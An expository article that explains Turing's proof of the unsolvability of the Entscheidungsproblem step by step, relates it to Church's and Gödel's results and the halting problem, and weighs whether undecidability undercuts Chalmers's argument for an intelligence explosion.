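# Turing's proof of the unsolvability of the Entscheidungsproblem and its use in arguments against the technological singularity

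## The decision problem, Turing machines and the idea of a singularity

The Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem") is the question of whether one mechanical procedure can tell, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid, meaning true no matter what its terms stand for. The mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed it in 1928. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such procedure exists. Turing's proof used an abstract computer that Church soon named the Turing machine.

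The technological singularity, or intelligence explosion, is the forecast that once machines are more intelligent than people, they will design still more intelligent machines, and intelligence will quickly rise far above the human level. Some sceptics argue that the mathematics of the 1930s rules this out, because if there are questions no machine can settle, there is a limit to what machines can do. Many of these sceptics rely on a related result instead of the Entscheidungsproblem itself. Some cite the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the run ever ends. Others cite Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns what can be proved from the axioms of arithmetic. The three results are closely related, but an argument that works with one may fail with another.

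### Formulas, validity and proof

First-order logic is the standard formal language of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", applied to objects and the relations between them. Take the sentence "If there is someone whom everybody admires, then everybody admires someone." With A(x, y) for "x admires y", ∃ for "there exists" and ∀ for "for all", it becomes

∃y ∀x A(x, y) → ∀x ∃y A(x, y).

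If everybody admires Maria, then each person admires someone, namely Maria, so the sentence holds. This reasoning does not depend on admiration or on people. The formula is still true if A means "is smaller than" and the objects are numbers. Logicians call a formula valid when it is true under every such interpretation.

The converse, "If everybody admires someone, then there is someone whom everybody admires," is not valid, because it is false of a group of two people who each admire only themselves. It is still satisfiable, since it is true of some other groups. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable.

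Provability seems to be a different property from validity. A formula is provable if someone can derive it from a fixed list of axioms, by fixed rules, in a finite number of steps. A finished proof can be checked mechanically, but validity can't be checked directly because there are infinitely many interpretations, many of which contain infinitely many objects.

Gödel showed in his 1929 dissertation, published in 1930, that a formula is provable exactly when it is valid. It is easy to show that every provable formula is valid, because the rules never lead from truth to falsehood. The converse, that every valid formula is provable, is the completeness theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) works through a simple case, a formula of the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", where ψ contains no further "for all" or "there exists". One tries to make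 the formula true along a chain: ψ(x₀, x₁), then ψ(x₁, x₂), and so on.

- Perhaps some finite stretch of the chain has no solution. That failure is a matter of "and", "or" and "not" alone, and Gödel could turn it into a proof of the formula's negation.
- Perhaps every finite stretch has a solution. Then some of these solutions extend one another without end, and together they make up an infinite interpretation in which the formula is true.

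So every formula either is satisfiable or has a provable negation. The negation of a valid formula is not satisfiable, so the valid formula itself must be provable.

"Complete" here describes the rules of logic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 does not conflict with the completeness theorem, because it is about the axioms of arithmetic, which leave some statements neither provable nor refutable.

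### The question of 1928

Hilbert and Ackermann asked for a procedure that decides, in finitely many operations, whether any given formula is valid. Church and Turing later framed the problem in terms of provability, which is equivalent by Gödel's completeness theorem. Hilbert and Ackermann called it "the main problem of mathematical logic" and expected a solution, with some reason. A truth table decides whether a formula built only from "and", "or" and "not" is valid, and Leopold Löwenheim had found a method in 1915 for formulas with only one-place predicates, such as "is mortal". The sentence about admiration needs a two-place relation. Logicians found methods for several restricted patterns of such formulas, but nobody had a method for all of them.

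A procedure for deciding validity would also have answered questions in mathematics outside logic. If a mathematical theory has a finite list of axioms, they can be joined with "and" into one formula, Ax. A conjecture S follows from the axioms exactly when the formula Ax → S is valid, so the procedure would determine whether any conjecture in the theory has a proof. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* points out, a mathematician who searches for a proof gains certainty only by finding one. Failure may mean that there is no proof or that the mathematician missed it, and the procedure would show which. It would also settle whether the theory is consistent, since one could test whether both a statement and its negation are provable.

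Some mathematical theories don't fit this scheme directly because they need infinitely many axioms, as first-order arithmetic does with its usual axioms. Hilbert and Ackermann's broadest claim concerned a richer logic, whose formulas can also quantify over properties and relations. They claimed that solving the decision problem for this logic would make it possible, at least in principle, to decide whether any mathematical proposition is provable.

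In 1921 Heinrich Behmann, a student of Hilbert's, described a decision procedure as a "philosophers' stone" that would let mathematicians delegate the proving of theorems to labourers, but would also turn mathematics into "one enormous triviality". The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy told an audience in 1928 that he expected no such set of rules to exist and thought this "very fortunate", since the rules would put mathematicians out of work. John von Neumann also suspected that no procedure existed, but admitted in 1927 that he had no idea how anyone could prove it. A proof that no procedure exists requires an exact definition of a procedure, whereas one can prove that a procedure exists simply by producing it.

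### What a Turing machine is

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, analysed computation by describing a person who calculates by rote. The person writes symbols on squared paper and can take in only a limited number of them at a glance. Turing's example is that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The person is always in one of a finite number of states of mind, and what they do next depends only on that state and the symbols in view.

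Strip this down and the result is a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol, and it scans one square at a time. It has a finite number of internal states. A finite table of rules fixes, for each pair of state and scanned symbol, what to print, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. A machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end on a blank tape needs two rules:

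1. In the first state, print 0, move right and enter the second state.
2. In the second state, print 1, move right and enter the first state.

Machines with more elaborate tables can add numbers, compute the digits of π or search for proofs. One of them, the universal machine, reads the table of any other machine from its own tape and imitates that machine step by step. A modern computer is, in outline, a universal machine with a finite memory.

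A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that the purpose is to avoid counting a calculation as impossible merely because memory or time runs out. Some functions that a Turing machine can compute would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Removing these limits makes negative results strong, because if a Turing machine cannot do something even with unlimited tape and time, no faster chip or larger data centre of the ordinary kind can do it either.

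### Decidable, semi-decidable and the Church–Turing thesis

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some Turing machine answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. Because one machine must handle every input, an undecidable problem may still have many cases that machines answer easily.

A problem is semi-decidable if a machine can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". Validity in first-order logic is semi-decidable. Turing noted that a machine can produce all the provable formulas one after another, so every valid formula eventually appears. A formula that has not appeared yet may still appear later, so its absence so far doesn't show that it is invalid. Turing remarked that waiting for either the formula or its negation would settle the question if one of them were always provable, but often neither is. The reversed sentence about admiration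 is true in some groups and false in others, so neither it nor its negation will ever appear. The halting problem is also semi-decidable, because a machine can run the program and answer "yes" if it stops.

Turing's theorem is about Turing machines, while Hilbert and Ackermann asked about mechanical procedures in general. The Church–Turing thesis connects the two by claiming that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a mechanical procedure can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is mechanical if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, if it produces its result in a finite number of steps, and if a person could carry it out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity.

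This is a thesis rather than a theorem, because nobody can prove that an informal idea coincides with a formal definition. Turing conceded that all arguments for it are "bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The logician Emil Post called Church's version a "working hypothesis" in need of continual verification. The evidence is still good. Church had defined calculability in two other ways that look nothing like Turing's machines, and all the definitions cover the same functions. Gödel, who had found Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory, accepted the thesis after he saw Turing's analysis.

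The original thesis is about what a person can work out by rote, so a physical device that could compute more would not refute it. A hypothetical machine that computes something no Turing machine can, such as one that solves the halting problem, is called a super-Turing machine, and this kind of computing is also called hypercomputation.

### The argument for a singularity

The statistician I. J. Good worked in Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human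 intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

The novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to ideas of this kind in 1983, and it has since acquired several senses. In the strictest sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity in a finite time. If machines double their own speed every two years of subjective work, the doublings take two years, then one, then half a year, and 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years. Physics presumably rules this out. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses the word only for Good's explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite, and turns Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. The premises use AI for machine intelligence of at least human level, AI+ for machine intelligence greater than that of the most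 intelligent human, and AI++ for machine intelligence as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

1. Barring defeaters, AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.

Therefore, barring defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These timescales are cautious for the field. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

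Defeaters are things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Chalmers keeps the term narrow because his conclusion would be nearly empty if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater.

Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that unthinking evolution has already produced human-level intelligence. Premise 2 rests on the idea of an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve. Software and learning algorithms are extendible, but copying a brain more and more faithfully is not, since a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original.

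Premise 3 makes Good's argument explicit. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than its creator, and let each system design the next. Chalmers assumes that a system significantly more intelligent than its predecessor can always design one significantly more intelligent than any its predecessor could design. He calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most promising point for an opponent to challenge. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would keep rising but level off about 21 per cent above the starting point, so there would be no explosion.

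### Where undecidability could enter

A theorem about the limits of machines can matter to the argument only by making one of the three premises false. It cannot serve as a defeater, because a defeater stops a capable designer from acting, whereas such a theorem would mean that the designer was never capable. It also has no bearing on whether the timescale is decades or centuries, because it does not involve time.

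Premise 1 is the target for anyone who believes that human beings can do something no Turing machine can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose both argued for this view from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, not from the Entscheidungsproblem. Chalmers replies that the argument does not require an AI to be a Turing machine, or even a computer. Penrose thinks the brain exploits nonalgorithmic quantum processes. If it does, engineers might one day build a device that exploits them too. This reply preserves the premise, but the AI would then be a super-Turing machine, so the reply gives little support to someone who expects the singularity to come from ordinary computers.

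In premise 2 people improve the method that gave them AI, and in premise 3 machines design better machines. A sceptic might attack both by holding that anything truly above the human level would have to be super-Turing, so that no improvement to ordinary software would yield it and no ordinary computer could design it. The logician Selmer Bringsjord has argued that ordinary computers cannot create superintelligence. A sceptic might also ask how a program could determine that its successor is an improvement, given that no general method settles such questions for all programs. This objection applies to premise 3 and arises again with every generation. But an undecidability theorem excludes a method that works in every case, and Chalmers needs only a finite run of improvements, perhaps a hundred, which does not require such a method.

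## Turing's proof that no machine can decide first-order logic

Turing first proved that no Turing machine can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it ever prints the symbol 0. He then showed how to turn this question, for any given machine, into a question about whether a certain formula of first-order logic is provable. A machine that could decide provability could therefore also determine whether any given machine ever prints 0. Since no machine can do this, no machine can solve the Entscheidungsproblem.

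### Machines as numbers

Before one machine can test another, someone has to write the second machine's table on the first machine's tape. Turing devised a code for this. He numbered the states q1, q2, … and the symbols S0, S1, …, where S0 is a blank, S1 is 0 and S2 is 1. Take the two-rule machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1, … without end. Turing's shorthand gives the state, the scanned symbol, the symbol to print, the move (R for "right") and the next state, so the first rule becomes

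q1 S0 S1 R q2.

Turing replaced each state qi by the letter D followed by i letters A, and each symbol Sj by D followed by j letters C. A semicolon marks the end of each rule, so this rule becomes DADDCRDAA; in letters. He then replaced each character with a digit: A = 1, C = 2, D = 3, L = 4, R = 5, N = 6 (for "no move") and the semicolon = 7. The rule becomes 3133253117, and the whole two-rule machine becomes the number 313325311731133225317.

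Anyone can recover the table from the number. Many numbers, such as 1, describe no machine, but a machine can check whether a given number does. Someone who goes through 1, 2, 3, … will therefore eventually come to every Turing machine. Some machines on this list do the same thing as others, because adding a rule that never applies changes a machine's number but not what it prints.

### The universal machine

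Turing next gave the full table of the universal machine, U. At the start, U's tape holds the coded table of some machine M. To the right of the table, U writes a series of snapshots of M's run. Each snapshot, which Turing called a complete configuration, records the symbols on M's tape, the square M is scanning and M's current state. U gets from one snapshot to the next in four stages:

1. It finds M's state and scanned symbol in the latest snapshot.
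2. It compares them with the rules in the coded table, one after another, until it finds the rule for that state and symbol.
3. If the rule tells M to print 0 or 1, U prints that digit as well.
4. It writes a new snapshot, which is a copy of the old one with the changes that the rule requires.

All of this is copying and comparing strings of letters, so a fixed table is enough for U, however large M's table is. Turing wrote U's table with many abbreviations. In *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection of Turing's papers with commentary, the philosopher Jack Copeland and Andrés Sicard put its length without them at nearly 4,000 instructions.

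Donald Davies, who joined Turing's group at the National Physical Laboratory in London in 1947, found several mistakes in the published table that would now count as programming errors, and told him about them. Davies recalled that Turing was very annoyed and replied that they didn't matter, because "the thing was right in principle". Davies later published corrections and agreed that the errors don't affect the main argument, which depends only on the existence of a machine that can run all the others.

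### The diagonal argument

Turing was interested in machines that never finish, unlike most programs today. A machine that computes π, for example, prints binary digits for ever and uses other symbols for its rough work. Turing called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many 0s and 1s, and circular if it prints only finitely many. A circular machine may stop, or it may keep moving without printing another digit.

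It can be very hard to tell whether a machine is circular or circle-free. For example, a machine could work through the whole numbers and print a 1 whenever it finds two primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. This machine is circle-free exactly if there are infinitely many such pairs, so a general test for circle-free machines would settle a well-known problem in number theory.

Turing proved that no machine can carry out such a test. His proof adapts the diagonal argument with which Georg Cantor had shown that nobody can arrange all the real numbers in a list. Put the circle-free machines in order of their numbers, and write the digits that each one prints in a row. With invented digits, the top of the list might look like this:

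| | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 on the list | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Machine 2 on the list | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Machine 3 on the list | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Machine 4 on the list | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

The diagonal is 0, 0, 1, 0, …, and flipping every digit gives 1, 1, 0, 1, …. This sequence differs from row 1 in its first digit, from row 2 in its second, and so on. It is therefore not on the list, so no circle-free machine prints it.

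To print the flipped sequence, a machine would go down the list of circle-free machines, run each one until it had printed enough digits, and flip the digit on the diagonal. Turing pointed out that it would first have to pick out the circle-free machines. If some machine D could tell which machines are circle-free, another machine could use D to follow this procedure and print the flipped sequence. Since no machine prints that sequence, D does not exist.

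Turing considered this proof "perfectly sound" but worried that it might leave the reader feeling that "there must be something wrong". He therefore gave another version, which shows exactly where D would fail. It uses the diagonal itself, without the flipping. Suppose that D exists, and combine it with the universal machine to make a machine H. For each number N = 1, 2, 3, …, H does the following:

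1. It uses D to test N. If N is not the number of a circle-free machine, H goes on to N + 1.
2. If N is the number of a circle-free machine, H counts how many such machines it has found so far, including this one. Call the count R.
3. It runs machine N until that machine has printed R digits. H prints the last of these digits as its own output and goes on to N + 1.

H has a finite table, so it also has a number, K. Eventually H reaches K, and D has to classify H, the machine that contains it.

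If D classifies H as circular, H skips K and moves on to K + 1. D takes only a finite time over each later number, and infinitely many of those numbers describe circle-free machines, so H prints digits for ever. H is therefore circle-free, which contradicts D's classification.

Suppose instead that D classifies H as circle-free. When H reaches K, it has printed R − 1 digits, one for each circle-free machine before K. To get the next digit, it must run machine K, which is H itself, until that machine has printed R digits. The simulated H works through the numbers below K, prints the same R − 1 digits, then reaches K and starts its own simulation of H. That simulation also reaches K and starts another, and so on without end. H therefore prints only R − 1 digits, so it is circular, and D was wrong again.

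D must give one of these two answers, because it is supposed to classify every number in finite time. So no such machine exists. Turing assumed nothing about how D works, so the argument applies to any ordinary program, however cleverly it is designed.

The machine that a tester fails to classify depends on the tester, so the proof does not identify a single machine that nobody can classify. A different tester might classify H correctly but fail on the machine built from that tester in the same way. Turing discussed this later in the paper, using the sequence whose nth digit is 1 if n is the number of a circle-free machine and 0 otherwise. No machine prints this sequence. As far as Turing knew, people might still be able to work out any given number of its digits, but not by one uniform process. After enough digits, they would need "an essentially new method" to get further.

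### Whether a machine ever prints 0

Turing could not easily carry this result over to logic, because a machine is circle-free only if it prints digits forever, and no single step of its run establishes that. He wanted a question for which a "yes" becomes certain at some step, because a finite proof can describe the machine's run up to that step. One such question, now called the printing problem, is whether a machine ever prints 0.

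Suppose a machine E could solve the printing problem. For any machine M, let M1 be a machine that behaves like M but prints a different mark in place of the first 0. Let M2 replace the first two 0s in this way, M3 the first three, and so on. A machine G could then use E to test M, M1, M2, … in turn, and print a 0 for each one that never prints 0.

If M prints exactly two 0s, then M and M1 each print a 0 but M2 doesn't, so G prints a 0 when it gets to M2. If M prints infinitely many 0s, every machine in the sequence still prints a 0, so G never does. G therefore prints a 0 exactly when M prints only finitely many 0s. Since G is also a machine, E can test it, and the result shows whether M prints infinitely many 0s. The same construction works for 1s. Together the two results would show whether M is circle-free, which no machine can determine for every M, so E cannot exist.

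The argument uses E twice, first as a part of G and then to test G. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that recognising circle-free machines is strictly harder than the printing problem. The printing problem is semi-decidable, because if M prints 0, running M for long enough will confirm it. The circle-free problem is not semi-decidable, and neither is the opposite problem of recognising circular machines. So no mechanical method can turn each question about whether a machine is circle-free into a single question about printing. Turing's argument still works because it assumes that E can solve the printing problem for every machine, including machines that contain E.

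### Writing a machine as a formula

In the last part of the paper Turing constructed, for each machine M, a formula that he called Un(M). Its intended meaning is that M prints 0 at some step. First-order logic has no built-in vocabulary for tapes or steps, so he introduced relations for them. He used single letters, but the following names are easier to read:

- Blank(x, y), Zero(x, y) and One(x, y) mean that at step x, square y is blank, bears a 0 or bears a 1.
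- Scan(x, y) means that at step x, M is scanning square y.
- Q1(x), Q2(x) and so on mean that at step x, M is in state q1, q2 and so on.
- Next(x, y) means that y comes immediately after x.

Steps and squares share one set of numbers, so Next covers both "the next step" and "the next square to the right".

Un(M) has the form "if M starts on a blank tape and follows its rules, then at some step some square bears a 0". Relations such as Scan and Next describe the machine only under the intended interpretation, but a valid formula must be true under every interpretation. The "if" part must therefore state everything about M needed to derive the conclusion by logic alone.

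### A worked example

Here is a machine with two states that prints 1, 0, 1, 0, … on a blank tape:

| State | Scanned symbol | Print | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | blank | 1 | right | q2 |
| q2 | blank | 0 | right | q1 |

Five groups of formulas describe it. They are a simplified version of Turing's and use one further relation, Before(x, y), which means that x comes somewhere before y. Any variable other than u that has no quantifier is read as "for all".

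**Order.** Every number has a next one, and Before behaves like an ordering:

- ∀x ∃y Next(x, y)
- Next(x, y) → Before(x, y)
- Before(x, y) & Before(y, z) → Before(x, z)

**Start.** At the first step, M is in state q1, it is scanning the first square and the whole tape is blank. The letter u stands for both the first step and the first square:

- Q1(u) & Scan(u, u) & ∀y Blank(u, y)

**Rule 1.** If M is in state q1 and the scanned square is blank, then at the next step that square bears a 1, M is scanning the square to the right and M is in state q2:

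- Q1(x) & Scan(x, y) & Blank(x, y) & Next(x, x′) & Next(y, y′) → One(x′, y) & Scan(x′, y′) & Q2(x′)

**Rule 2.** The second row of the table becomes a formula in the same way:

- Q2(x) & Scan(x, y) & Blank(x, y) & Next(x, x′) & Next(y, y′) → Zero(x′, y) & Scan(x′, y′) & Q1(x′)

**Other squares.** Any square before or after the scanned one keeps its symbol. For blanks this is

- Scan(x, y) & Next(x, x′) & (Before(y, z) or Before(z, y)) & Blank(x, z) → Blank(x′, z)

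and there are similar formulas for Zero and One.

The formula Un(M) is then

∃u (Order & Start & Rule 1 & Rule 2 & Other squares) → ∃s ∃t Zero(s, t).

To prove it, assume that there is a u for which the "if" part holds. By Order there is some v with Next(u, v), and then some w with Next(v, w). Under the intended interpretation, u, v and w are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The derivation takes five lines:

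1. Start gives Q1(u), Scan(u, u) and Blank(u, u).
2. From line 1 and Next(u, v), Rule 1 gives One(v, u), Scan(v, v) and Q2(v). The machine has printed its 1 and moved to the second square.
3. Start also gives Blank(u, v), and Next(u, v) gives Before(u, v). By the formula for other squares, Blank(v, v) follows. The second square is still blank when the machine gets there.
4. From lines 2 and 3 and Next(v, w), Rule 2 gives Zero(w, v).
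5. Therefore ∃s ∃t Zero(s, t).

These lines do not depend on what the relations mean, so Un(M) is provable. Suppose the second row of the table made the machine print 1 instead of 0. Under the intended interpretation, the "if" part of the new formula would be true, because it would describe the machine correctly, but the "then" part would be false. The formula would not be valid, so it could not be proved.

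Turing's published proof failed at a step like line 3, which looks like a formality. His original formula stated that each square either is the scanned one or keeps its symbol. But nothing in the formula made it possible to prove that a given square was not the scanned one, so it could not be used to prove that the square kept its symbol. The same clause also failed to cover all the symbols. Paul Bernays, a close collaborator of Hilbert's, noticed the errors, and Turing credited him in a correction published in 1937. The correction rewrote the clause and added a relation for "x precedes y", which the example above calls Before, but kept the plan of the proof.

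### The two lemmas and the conclusion

Turing's proof rests on two lemmas, which together establish that Un(M) is provable exactly when M prints 0.

**Lemma 1. If M prints 0 at some step, then Un(M) is provable.** The proof extends the five-line example above to every machine. For each step n, Turing wrote a formula that describes the complete configuration of M at that step. The description of step 0 follows from the starting conditions, and the description of step n + 1 follows from the description of step n and the rule that M applies there. If M prints a 0 at step one million, the derivation has about a million stages, but it is finite and ends with a description of a tape containing that 0.

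**Lemma 2. If Un(M) is provable, then M prints 0 at some step.** A provable formula is true under every interpretation, so Un(M) is true under the intended one. Its "if" part is true under that interpretation because M starts on a blank tape and follows its rules. The "then" part must therefore be true, so a 0 appears on the tape.

Neither lemma depends on Gödel's completeness theorem. Turing proves Lemma 1 by constructing the required formal proof directly, and Lemma 2 needs only the easier fact that the rules of logic never lead from true statements to false ones.

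Suppose that some machine could decide, for every formula, whether it is provable. Copeland nicknames this machine "Hilbert's dream". Given the table of any machine M, another machine could write out Un(M) and pass it to Hilbert's dream. If the result was "provable", M would print 0 at some step, by Lemma 2. If the result was "not provable", M would never print 0, by Lemma 1. This would solve the printing problem for every M, which no machine can do, so Hilbert's dream cannot exist. By the Church–Turing thesis, no other mechanical procedure can decide provability either. Since the provable formulas are exactly the valid ones, this also answers Hilbert and Ackermann's question about validity.

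Provability is still semi-decidable, because a machine that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find one if it exists, but the search never ends if there is none. If a machine could compute a limit on the length of the search from the formula, it could decide provability by searching up to that limit and answering "no" if it found no proof. Since Turing showed that no machine can decide provability, no such computable limit exists.

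Logicians had already solved the problem for several restricted patterns of formulas, so Turing also looked at which pattern his own formulas needed. He found that Un(M) can be written with all its quantifiers at the front, in the order ∀∃∀ followed by a few more ∃. He needed at least five of these final quantifiers in the original paper and four after the correction. No decision procedure exists even for formulas of this one pattern. According to Hostert's *The Undecidability of First-order Logic over Small Signatures*, a single two-place relation is also enough to make first-order logic undecidable, whereas with only one-place predicates and functions it is decidable. Hostert's research group at Saarland University has formalised these results, writing them out in full detail so that a computer can check them.

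### Church's proof

Church reached the same conclusion slightly earlier, using the lambda calculus instead of machines. The lambda calculus is a notation for functions in which all calculation consists of substitution. For instance, λx.xx is the function that takes an input x and returns xx. Applying it to y means replacing each x in xx with y, which gives yy. Numbers can also be written as functions. *The Entscheidungsproblem and Alan Turing* (Brodkorb, 2019) gives the number 2 as λsz.s(s(z)), a function that applies s twice.

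Some of these calculations never end. If the input to λx.xx is λx.xx itself, the substitution yields the original expression, as does each one after it. Church proved that no function definable in the lambda calculus can decide, for every expression, whether it can be reduced to a form in which no substitutions remain. This problem plays the same role in Church's work as the circle-free problem does in Turing's.

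Church published two results about logic in 1936. In the earlier one, which he had presented in a lecture in April 1935, he proved that the system of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, is undecidable if it is omega-consistent. A system is omega-consistent if it never proves "some number has property F" while also proving that 1 does not have F, that 2 does not, and so on for every number. In a short note completed in April 1936, he removed this condition and proved that first-order logic is undecidable.

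Turing learned of this work that spring, when his own paper was almost finished, so priority for the theorem belongs to Church. In August Turing added an appendix outlining a proof that his machines and the lambda calculus can compute the same sequences. His main advantage was in the last step, from "no machine can do it" to "no mechanical procedure can do it", because he had analysed what a person does when calculating by rote. Church acknowledged this in a review of Turing's paper, writing that Turing's definition makes the link with the ordinary idea of an effective method "evident immediately".

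### How the theorem differs from Gödel's

Turing described his result as "quite different" from Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel had shown that the system of *Principia Mathematica*, if consistent, contains statements that are neither provable nor refutable in it. Turing showed that no general method can tell which formulas are provable.

Gödel's and Turing's theorems are easy to confuse because the word "undecidable" is used for both. In Gödel's theorem, it describes a single statement that a particular set of axioms neither proves nor refutes. In Turing's, it describes a problem with infinitely many cases. Every formula either has a proof or doesn't, so each case has a definite answer, but no single method finds the answer in all of them.

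A system can be decidable even if it neither proves nor refutes some statements. First-order logic with only one-place predicates, for example, proves neither "everything is mortal" nor its negation, yet Löwenheim's method correctly determines that neither is provable.

As Turing remarked, a consistent system that is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every statement, must be decidable. Copeland notes that Hilbert's school seems to have overlooked this simple point, since Bernays had written that completeness is a weaker requirement than decidability.

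Turing's result also implies a version of Gödel's theorem. The steps and squares of a Turing machine can be numbered, so the language of arithmetic can express the statement "machine M prints 0 at some step". Suppose a machine could list a set of axioms for arithmetic that proved only true statements and settled every statement of this kind. Then a machine could decide whether any given machine ever prints 0 by searching for a proof of the statement or of its negation. No machine can decide this, so the axioms must leave some such statement unsettled. Gödel later used Turing's analysis to define a formal system as any mechanical procedure for producing formulas, which allowed him to extend his theorem to every consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic.

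### The halting problem

Copeland points out that it is not strictly true that Turing proved the halting problem undecidable in 1936, because his paper contains no such statement. Many accounts nevertheless credit him with this result. *Undecidability of First-Order Logic*, a set of lecture notes from New Mexico State University, is typical in stating that he proved it and obtained the theorem about logic as a corollary. The logician Martin Davis named the halting problem and was apparently the first to state it. Davis thought it likely that he first used the term in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1952, and it appeared in his 1958 textbook.

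The historical mistake concerns the name and the wording more than the mathematical content. Hamkins and Nenu call the printing problem and the halting problem "almost identical", and each is easy to convert into the other. To find out whether a program halts, we can alter it so that it prints a special symbol at the point where it would stop, and nowhere else. The altered program prints the symbol if and only if the original halts. To find out whether a machine ever prints 0, we can alter it so that it stops as soon as it prints a 0 and otherwise runs for ever. A solution to either problem would therefore solve the other.

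One reason for the popularity of the halting problem is that its proof is so short. Brodkorb gives a version of it that uses machines with an input. Some machines halt when their input is their own number, and some do not. Suppose there were a machine, number e, that halts when its input is the number of a machine of the non-halting sort, and runs for ever on all other inputs. Now give machine e its own number as input:

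- If it halts, then e is the number of a machine that halts on its own number. By its design, machine e should then have run for ever.
- If it runs for ever, then e is the number of a machine that does not halt on its own number. By its design, machine e should then have halted.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so machine e cannot exist. But anyone with a machine that solved the halting problem could build e. Given input x, e would only have to test whether machine x halts on input x, then halt if it doesn't and loop forever if it does. So no machine can solve the halting problem.

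Modern courses usually prove Turing's theorem about logic from this starting point. Burgess's textbook chapter *The Undecidability of First-Order Logic* (2012) turns a machine and its input into sentences of logic. Slides from the Technical University of Munich, *Undecidability*, do the same with register machines, which store whole numbers in registers instead of symbols on a tape. These machines need only four kinds of instruction: set a register to 0, add 1 to it, copy one register to another, and jump to another line if two registers are equal. Both proofs use Turing's method, with "the program halts" in place of "the machine prints 0".

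A machine that could solve the halting problem could also solve the Entscheidungsproblem. For any formula A, we can write a program that searches through all possible proofs and stops if it finds a proof of A. This program halts exactly if A is provable. Since a solution to the Entscheidungsproblem would also solve the halting problem, the two are equally hard, and a sceptic of the singularity could cite either one equally well. The same is not true of Gödel's theorem, which is about what particular axioms can prove.

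## What the theorem rules out, and whether it caps machine intelligence

Church and Turing proved that no single procedure can handle every first-order formula, always finish, and always be right about whether the formula is valid. There are procedures that meet any two of these requirements.

### Procedures that sometimes fail

The search through all possible proofs works for every formula and is never wrong, but it may run forever if the formula is not valid. It can be changed to give an answer at once if the machine displays "not valid" from the start and switches to "valid" if it finds a proof. The display changes at most once, and for every formula it eventually becomes right and stays right. But while it reads "not valid", there is no general way to tell whether that answer is final.

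A machine could instead stop after a million steps and answer "don't know", so that it always finishes and is never wrong. Programmers can add tests so that it answers "don't know" less often, but it will still give that answer for infinitely many formulas. If there were only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers would produce the procedure that Church and Turing proved impossible. Likewise, a machine that guesses "not valid" after a million steps must be wrong about infinitely many formulas, since a table could correct any finite number of mistakes.

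A procedure that fails on infinitely many programs can still succeed on almost all of them. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied Turing machines whose tape has a left end and which crash if they try to move past it. They found a fast procedure that settles the halting problem for a share of n-state programs that approaches 100 per cent as n grows.

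The procedure works because almost all programs crash before they repeat a state. As long as a randomly chosen program keeps entering new states, its moves to the left and right behave like coin tosses, and a random walk that starts at the left end of the tape will eventually step off it. The procedure needs to run each program for at most n steps to see this happen. The proof fails for tapes that are infinite in both directions, where Hamkins and Miasnikov could guarantee an answer for only about 13.5 per cent of programs, those with no rule leading to the halt state.

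Percentages like these depend heavily on what counts as a program. As Hamkins and Miasnikov point out, if we count C++ programs with syntax errors as programs that do nothing, almost all C++ programs are trivial. The percentages also don't carry over from the halting problem to the Entscheidungsproblem, because converting one problem into another does not preserve proportions. So the result shows that an algorithm can solve nearly every case of an undecidable problem, but not that the cases people care about are easy.

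### Classes of formulas that a machine can decide

A procedure can always finish with the right answer if it covers only formulas of certain restricted forms. The main decidable classes include formulas with only one-place predicates, the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, and formulas with only two variables.

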